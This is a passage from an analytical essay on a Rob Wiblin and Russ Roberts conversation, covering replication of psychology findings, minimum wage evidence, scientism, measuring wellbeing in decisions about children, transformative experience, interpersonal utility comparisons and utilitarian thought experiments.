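Wiblin then asked why Roberts criticised empirical research so much more often than theory or common sense. Roberts confessed that he often rejects a finding because it fails his "sniff test", meaning that it seems implausible before he looks at the data.

His example came from the psychology of priming, the idea that a word or image can influence people's behaviour without their noticing. In *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996), John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked students to make sentences out of jumbled words. Some got words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". A researcher secretly timed the students as they left down the corridor, and those who had seen these words took about a second longer to walk roughly ten metres.

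Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with more people and with infrared sensors in place of a stopwatch, and found no difference. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking, and only those experimenters' participants slowed down. Roberts had distrusted the original finding on instinct, but it took an experiment to suggest what might have produced it.

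Several such successes had made Roberts think, "I'm really good at this sniff thing." His counterexample was a film of people passing a basketball, from an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999). While viewers count the passes, someone in a gorilla suit walks through the players, and about half the viewers don't notice. Roberts kept the gorilla secret so that listeners could try the experiment. He had thought the result absurd, although he vaguely remembered being fooled by it.

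Then he lost a fan at home in Maryland. It was six feet tall and stood in front of the door to his back porch. He walked around it to look for it in his office, and had to ask his wife where it was. The experience made him "a little bit more skeptical" about common sense.

Someone who trusts every published study will wrongly accept the slow-walking finding, while someone who relies on intuition will wrongly reject the gorilla finding. Roberts's successes don't show how often he makes the second mistake, because people remember their good guesses. He could find out by writing down his predictions before anyone attempts a replication. Wiblin had made a quiz in which people guess which findings will replicate, though he mentions it only in his introduction to the episode.

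### Do minimum wages cost jobs?

Wiblin used the minimum wage to test whether Roberts was consistent. Common sense suggests that raising it makes poor workers richer, but textbook theory predicts that employers will hire fewer of them. Some American studies find little job loss, and Roberts had often told EconTalk listeners that he didn't trust those studies. Wiblin wondered whether Roberts should trust the theory a bit less instead.

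Roberts replied that a higher minimum wage certainly helps some workers who keep their jobs, at least financially. But he said they may have to work harder or lose training, effects that economists give less attention because jobs are easier to count. On jobs, he said the evidence from the 1950s to the early 1990s had been "overwhelming" that low-skilled workers lost out. He thought later studies were more mixed and accepted that the question was more open than in 1970, but he doubted that better data explained the change.

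Better comparisons explain at least some of it. David Card and Alan Krueger (1994) surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which hadn't. They found no fall in employment in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at national figures over time, where it is easy to mistake the effect of a recession for that of a wage law. Other economists disputed the New Jersey result, but many copied the method.

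Roberts doubted the newer studies mainly because of an apparent contradiction. People who support minimum wages often say companies will move a factory to Mexico or Asia to save a little on wages. How can the same companies not respond when the minimum wage goes up?

This argument is weaker than it sounds. A factory can move to Mexico, but a restaurant in New Jersey has to stay near its customers, and it can raise its prices knowing that its local competitors face the same law. In theory, a moderate minimum wage can also leave employment unchanged, or even raise it, if employers have enough power to hold wages down because workers can't easily go elsewhere. And even if advocates did contradict themselves, we still wouldn't know how many jobs a higher wage eliminates.

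Roberts seemed aware of some of this. He called himself "extremely biased in favor of free markets", said he was prone to disregard evidence against his worldview, and admitted that he had just done so. He added that the other side might be doing the same.

Two recent reviews show how much room there is for that. David Neumark and Peter Shirley (2022), in *Myth or Measurement*, collected the main estimates from American studies published since the early 1990s and found that nearly 80% were negative, with stronger evidence for teenagers and less-skilled workers. Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, asked instead how large the losses were. They used this measure:

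own-wage elasticity = percentage change in employment ÷ percentage change in average wage

The median estimate across 72 published studies was −0.13, which implies that if a higher minimum wage raises a group's average wage by 10%, employment in the group falls by 1.3%. The group's total pay would still rise by about 8.6%, since 1.10 × 0.987 ≈ 1.086.

Most estimates can be negative while the typical one is small, so the two reviews are less opposed than they look. Together they support Roberts's belief that minimum wages usually cost some jobs and Wiblin's suspicion that he was giving the theory too much weight. The theory Roberts relied on predicts the direction of the effect, but someone choosing a policy also needs to know its size. (Whether gains for most workers can justify losses for a few is a moral question, which no estimate of this kind can answer.)

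### Scientism and tradition

Roberts was criticising what is usually called scientism, misplaced confidence that the methods of natural science can settle questions about people and society, though he doesn't use the word in the interview. Friedrich Hayek, one of the two economists in Roberts's rap videos, made the idea well known among economists. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he described the scientistic attitude as a "mechanical and uncritical application of habits of thought" to fields other than those where the habits formed. He also complained that economists treat whatever they can measure as important and neglect the rest, which is very close to Roberts's complaint about counting jobs.

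Roberts made the charge most openly when Wiblin argued for working on relations with China. He said his problem with the argument could be "summed up in the two words, 'political science'", and wondered who had put "science" after "political". He had also told Wiblin that randomised trials can mislead people into overconfidence and are only one of many ways to learn about the world. He still credited science with "99.9% of the things that make our life pleasant".

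The charge of scientism doesn't fit Wiblin very well, since he had already called career choice an art. It fits GiveWell's use of the word "proven" in 2011 much better. The 1–2% multiplier is harder to classify. GiveWell was using it to express distrust of a trial, which is the opposite of scientism, but it was a judgement that looked like a measurement, and much of the recommendation depended on it.

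Roberts added tradition to theory, data and common sense as a fourth guide, one he thought had gone out of fashion. For most of history, he said, married people didn't decide whether to have children, because it was a given in their religion and families. He left open whether such customs represent "the wisdom of crowds or the stupidity of crowds". Wiblin pointed out that most people in history had also been farmers, and that many had caught smallpox. Roberts agreed that something's being part of the human experience was not a compelling reason to do it. He still felt that having children was different, and explained why by describing how his late father lived on in him and his children.

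Tradition does have one advantage over a trial, because people have tried it in many places and over many generations. But nobody kept a comparison group, and customs can last because powerful people benefit from them, as slavery did. Tradition is also a limited guide for a donor. Under Jewish tradition, Roberts should give away a tenth of his income, but that tradition is much older than deworming pills and can't show him whether they work.

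## Can wellbeing be measured and added up across people?

Even a perfect deworming trial could show only how much more people earned or weighed. A donor would still have to judge how much better their lives had become, and how that compared with what the same money could do for somebody else. Roberts doubted that a number could capture this for one person, let alone for two. He and Wiblin came to the subject through Wiblin's own decision about whether to have children.

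### Ten thousand undecided people

In 2019 the writer Julia Galef used Twitter to propose a study of 10,000 people who were unsure whether they wanted children. Researchers would ask them whether they enjoyed being around children, whether they already enjoyed their lives, and what they saw as the pros and cons of parenthood. Twenty years later the researchers would ask who had become a parent and whether they were glad.

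Several of Roberts's objections in the transcript from Wiblin and Harris were practical. A 25-year-old who waited for the results would be 45. Parents might not admit to a researcher, or to themselves, that having children had been a terrible mistake. And a long questionnaire is bound to produce some correlations by chance.

The worry about chance is the weakest of these. Wiblin had said he would pay attention to "a really strong correlation", and chance would almost never produce one in a sample as large as Galef's. Researchers who test 100 irrelevant questions at the usual 5% threshold will find about five that seem to predict regret. But if even half of Galef's 10,000 people became parents, a correlation of about 0.03 would pass that threshold, which is too weak to guide anybody.

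The worry about honesty has held up better. In *Parenting insights from Rob and 8 past guests* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), Wiblin, who then had a six-month-old son, calls "Do you regret having children?" "quite a stupid question". Answering yes means wishing a particular child out of existence, and most parents will refuse to do that even if their lives have got worse. He would now ask whether they would have been happier or more satisfied if they had taken a different path.

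Neither man discussed the difference between trying for a child and having one. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, describes the decision as one to try for a child, because many people who want children can't have them and others have them without meaning to. Galef's survey would therefore need to compare people who tried with people who didn't, whatever happened afterwards. A survey of parents alone would miss everyone who tried and failed.

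Roberts cared more about what the survey was trying to measure. He would rate how glad he was to have four children at 11 out of 10, but he thought a single number was a sterile way to describe being a parent. He called the experience "a giant matrix" of vomit, stitches, carpooling and delight. He believed that most parents are glad because of who they became, and that adding up good and bad days misses this. He thought anyone who wanted a sense of what parenthood is like would do better to read novels.

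Researchers can use more than one measure, though. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed parents while deciding whether to have children, told Wiblin that parenthood seemed on average to reduce pleasure and increase meaning. That supports Roberts, since a single happiness score would hide the trade-off. But anyone deciding whether to try for a child still has to weigh pleasure against meaning, even without putting numbers on them.

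Wiblin agreed it would be "insane" to decide whether to have children from a survey alone. He wanted to know his reference class, the people similar enough to him that their experience might predict his own. Roberts replied that if 92% of parents said they were glad, this would show only that 92% of the people who answered had said yes. But some findings do distinguish between kinds of parent. The economist Emily Oster told Wiblin's colleague Luisa Rodriguez that couples become less happy with each other after a first child, and that the drop is smaller for those who were happier beforehand or had planned the baby. A couple close to separating could learn something from that.

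### Dracula's offer

Roberts told Wiblin that someone without children has "no hope" of knowing what it is like to be a parent. He was drawing on *Transformative Experience* (2014) by the philosopher L. A. Paul, a former EconTalk guest. In her best-known example, Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that you can't understand it until you have done it. Paul (2019) points out in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* that their enthusiasm is poor evidence, because the bite may have changed what they want.

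An experience is transformative in her sense if it teaches you what something is like when you could not have learned this any other way, and also changes what you care about most. Both effects are problems for expected value calculations, which require you to put a value on each outcome before you choose. Suppose a woman rates her life without children at 6. By her present values, life as a parent would be a 3, but if she had a child her values would change and she would rate the same life at 9. Whether she should have a child depends on which set of values she uses, and she can't know in advance that she would rate life as a parent at 9.

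Roberts thought parents and childless people might well both be right about their own lives. Paul's conclusion is narrower. She tells people to consider whatever they can learn from science, doctors and friends, and her dilemma affects only those whose choice depends on what parenthood would feel like. It doesn't affect someone who has a child out of religious duty or to carry on a family.

Other philosophers think decision theory can meet Paul's challenges. Pettigrew reformulates it to do so in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. One way is to treat your future values as uncertain too. If 80% of people like the woman in the example come to rate parenthood at 9 and the rest at 2, its expected value is (0.8 × 9) + (0.2 × 2) = 7.6, which is higher than 6. A survey like Galef's could supply the 80% figure. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that Paul's first argument is fallacious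 and that her later one succeeds only by appealing to difficulties decision theorists already knew about.

The calculation still leaves open why the woman should defer to the person she would become. Wiblin's example of smallpox is useful here, because smallpox changed people too, and nobody takes that as a reason to catch it. His own experience of fatherhood fits Paul's argument only in part. He had expected it to make him less happy, and found himself a little happier. He even came to enjoy changing nappies, which he had not foreseen. But although he felt older and more cautious, he said "you're still mostly the same person". (He had an unusually calm baby.)

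Roberts made these arguments the basis of the book he was writing, *Wild Problems*. He told Pino (2023), in *Russ Roberts Says There's More to Life Than Maximizing Utility*, that a wild problem is one where the usual techniques of data and analysis "are not that helpful". One example is whether to marry, and the book discusses Charles Darwin, who listed the pros and cons before he married. As the reviewer Petrovich (2023) explains, Darwin could collect facts about other people's marriages but couldn't imagine his own. Roberts (2022) wants people facing such choices to think about flourishing and a life well lived instead of day-to-day satisfaction.

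The book also contains a rule that Roberts had not given Wiblin, which is to "privilege your principles" and not make trade-offs "when it comes to your essence" (quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's review for Econlib). This is good advice for someone tempted to have an affair, but less help to someone deciding whether to have a child, who may have no principle at stake either way. Roberts rejects what he calls "narrow utilitarianism", meaning running one's own life as a calculation of pleasures and pains. *The Economics of Life*, a review in Law & Liberty, asks "Who is he talking about?", and the description does not fit Wiblin, at least.

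### A stubbed toe and a car crash

With about ten minutes left, Wiblin turned to interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person's gain or loss in wellbeing is larger than another's. Roberts sometimes seemed to suggest that these were impossible even in principle. If so, Wiblin said, nobody could say whether stubbing his toe was worse than someone else suffering catastrophic injuries in a car accident, and his mind revolted at the idea.

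Roberts replied that everyone would rather stub a toe than be in a crash, and that he should "probably" stub his own toe to spare Wiblin a crash. He admitted he hadn't thought about the point before and called it a great one.

He conceded more than his reason strictly supports. If everybody prefers a stubbed toe to a crash, that shows only that a crash is worse than a stubbed toe for each person. To conclude that Roberts's stubbed toe matters less than Wiblin's crash, we also have to assume that the two men feel pain on roughly the same scale.

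The economist Lionel Robbins made this gap famous in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that looking into your own mind doesn't let you measure what is going on in someone else's, and that no blood test would measure satisfaction either. In a 1938 article he retold a story about a British official in India who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could not see how to prove him wrong scientifically. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists admitted that this was a moral assumption.

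### Why save the child?

Roberts compared the toe and the crash to Peter Singer's drowning child in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. You ought to wade in, although it will muddy your clothes. He draws from this the principle that if you can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. Death from hunger or disease is very bad, so the principle supports Singer's later appeal on Roberts's programme to give up luxuries. Singer doesn't think it matters that a dying child is far away or that other people could help instead.

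Roberts said rescuing the drowning child was "a moral imperative", even if it ruined his nice shoes. When Wiblin asked why, Roberts changed direction because, he joked, "I got to save my argument". He asked what this imperative implied for the rest of his life, such as whether he should walk past the pond every morning in case someone was drowning, and whether it justified confiscatory taxes. He also asked whether parents would watch their children less carefully if they came to rely on passing strangers. He thought each person had to decide for themselves.

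Roberts's questions about parents and taxes are reasonable, but a utilitarian would ask them too, because they are about what happens if everyone follows the rule. They also don't apply very well to malaria, which parents can't prevent just by paying attention. A minute later, Roberts answered Wiblin's "why" after all, with an interpersonal comparison. He said he was willing to make sacrifices for other people because "their gain is so large" that it is worth what he gives up.

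His harder question is where the duty stops. Singer's principle can require someone to keep giving until another gift would sacrifice something as important as what it prevents. Singer is less severe with actual donors. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019), he discusses a woman who had been spending a lot of money on a poor family she knew in Guatemala and wondered whether this was effective. He thought her help was great, and that she should also give something where it would do the most good. Roberts, who gives a tenth of his income and looks after his family, already lives by something like that compromise.

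### From two people to a country

Wiblin, a cheerful person, was confident that his life felt better than that of someone with major depression. He argued that if he could make comparisons like this, then someone could in principle add up the wellbeing of a whole country, however unreliable the measurements. Roberts didn't accept that what was true in the clear cases was also true in "cases where it's more complicated".

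The economist Amartya Sen had worked out a position between them in 1970, which he called partial comparability. His example was Nero, who supposedly played his fiddle while Rome burned. If we can't compare people's wellbeing at all, we can't say that the fire reduced the total wellbeing of Romans, because Nero's delight might have been immense. But a range of plausible exchange rates between Nero's pleasure and everyone else's misery is enough to reach that conclusion, even if we don't know the exact rate. Sen's rule ranks one outcome above another if its total wellbeing is larger at every rate in the range, and otherwise leaves the two unranked.

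Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann stubs her toe and loses 1 point on her own scale of wellbeing, while Ben is in a crash and loses 500 points on his. Let *r* be the number of Ann's points that equal one of Ben's, and suppose it could be anything from 0.1 to 10. In a closer case, a policy gives Ann 6 points and takes 4 from Ben, so the total change is 6 − 4*r* of Ann's points.

| *r* | Ben's crash, in Ann's points | Total effect of the policy, in Ann's points |
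|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −50 | +5.6 |
| 1 | −500 | +2 |
| 10 | −5,000 | −34 |

The crash is worse than the toe at every rate. It would still be worse if Ann were Robbins's Brahmin and Ben the untouchable, since 50 is far more than 1. The policy is good if *r* is below 1.5 and bad if it is above. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 0.8 and 1.25, the policy would be good at every rate in it, so people can settle more cases as they learn more about each other.

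Comparisons are therefore possible in principle, as Wiblin says, but Roberts is right that this doesn't guarantee an answer in a complicated case. Large numbers can help. If half a million people gain 6 points each and half a million lose 4, and they use the scale differently for reasons unrelated to the policy, the differences in how they use it mostly cancel and the total rises. Those differences don't cancel if one side habitually plays down its suffering. Wiblin found it odd to say that one country's happiness is 8 and another's 8.2, and a national habit of giving answers 2.5% higher would be enough to explain that gap.

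Separately, Roberts wasn't convinced that anyone could "design policy to make the nation happier". A government might know that less depression would be a gain but not know how to achieve it.

### A hundred million sadists

Roberts then called much of this a red herring. Suppose someone is executed in a gruesome and humiliating way in a public square, and a hundred million television viewers get a thrill from it. Most of us would say the execution is wrong however much the viewers enjoy it. Better measurement makes the problem worse. If each viewer gains 1 point and the victim loses a million, the total rises by 99 million, and it still rises by 90 million if each of the victim's points counts ten times.

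Wiblin agreed that it would be wrong because murder is unjust. He added that a utilitarian would have other reasons to object. A country full of people who enjoy executions is unlikely to turn out well, and once citizens realised that their society killed people capriciously, they would live in fear. Roberts agreed.

He recommended Ursula K. Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), about a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room. Wiblin's additional reasons are harder to use here because the citizens all know about the child and have no cause to fear that they will be next. Most of them accept the bargain, but a few leave and never come back.

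A utilitarian might answer, as the philosopher R. M. Hare did with cases like this, that we formed our moral instincts in the real world, where people who torture a child for the general good are almost always wrong about the benefit, and that everyone does better if nobody will even consider it. This is a sensible defence of firm rules, but it implies that if the world really were as Le Guin describes, the right thing would be to stay in Omelas and keep the child locked up.

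The utilitarian can also point out that countries let people drive fast on motorways, knowing that some will die so that millions can get home sooner. If no number of small benefits could outweigh a death, countries would have to stop allowing this. But nobody chooses the victims of motorways in advance, and nearly every driver can expect to benefit from the rule, while the child in Omelas cannot. Someone could therefore accept the motorway and still refuse Le Guin's bargain, but only if they care about how gains and losses are distributed as well as how large they are.

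### "There is no we"

Roberts returned to politics by saying, "There is no we. Lose the we." The transcript credits the slogan to "Arnold Klein", but he almost certainly meant Arnold Kling. Kling (2007), *So You Want to be a Masonomist*, has a section headed "Lose the we" and lists Roberts's blog among the leading ones in Kling's circle of economists. Kling criticises people who speak of what "we" should do and treat government as the embodiment of a higher moral purpose. He does not object to private generosity, and says he looks for charities with low overheads and programmes that seem to work. The slogan is therefore an argument against some government policies, and gives an effective altruist no reason to stop donating.

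Roberts thought most public policies help some groups by harming others. He returned to the minimum wage, which he believed helps more skilled low-paid workers by putting the least skilled out of work, and he found this "fundamentally immoral". Even if the job losses are as small as some recent studies suggest, the people who lose their jobs may already be among the worst off.

This is a serious moral objection, but the minimum wage differs from the execution. Viewers enjoy the execution because the victim suffers, whereas nobody's pay rise depends on a colleague's dismissal, and a government could compensate those who lose their jobs. The objection also applies to abolishing an existing minimum wage, which would cut some workers' pay so that others could find jobs. To oppose the law and favour its repeal, Roberts must also believe that governments should not interfere in agreements between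 employers and workers. As a classical liberal he holds something like this view, but he didn't defend it here.

Wiblin weighs the pros and cons but presumes in favour of inaction, because he also cares about autonomy. He thinks the government should leave people alone when the gains and losses are finely balanced, but he will accept a tax or a regulation when the gains are enormous compared with the losses. This fits the example of Ann and Ben rather well, since a government that followed his approach would act only if the gains outweighed the losses at every plausible exchange rate.

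Wiblin also wondered whether Roberts was conflating a philosophical question about the nature of wellbeing with a practical fear that politicians would abuse the numbers. Roberts said it was "all the above". He would stay away from any policy that he thought would lead to tyranny, even if the numbers looked good, because he worries about the worst outcomes as well as the average one. A utilitarian would also count tyranny as a harm, and could agree with him about many policies. Roberts made one exception to "there is no we", saying that everyone benefits from avoiding nuclear extermination, which is one of the causes Wiblin most wants people to work on.

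Roberts returned to the subject in the EconTalk episode *Erik Hoel on Effective Altruism, Utilitarianism, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, released on 26 September 2022. Hoel, a neuroscientist, argued that the utilitarianism underlying effective altruism is "a poison" that inevitably leads to repugnant conclusions. The philosopher Derek Parfit described the one named in the title. If only total wellbeing matters, a world of a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 point each, is better than a world of ten billion people with wonderful lives at 80 points each, since 1,000 billion is more than 800 billion. A donor can reject this reasoning and still buy malaria nets, because the children who need them already exist. It is a bigger problem for Wiblin's concern with the long-term future, because present choices help decide how many people will ever live.
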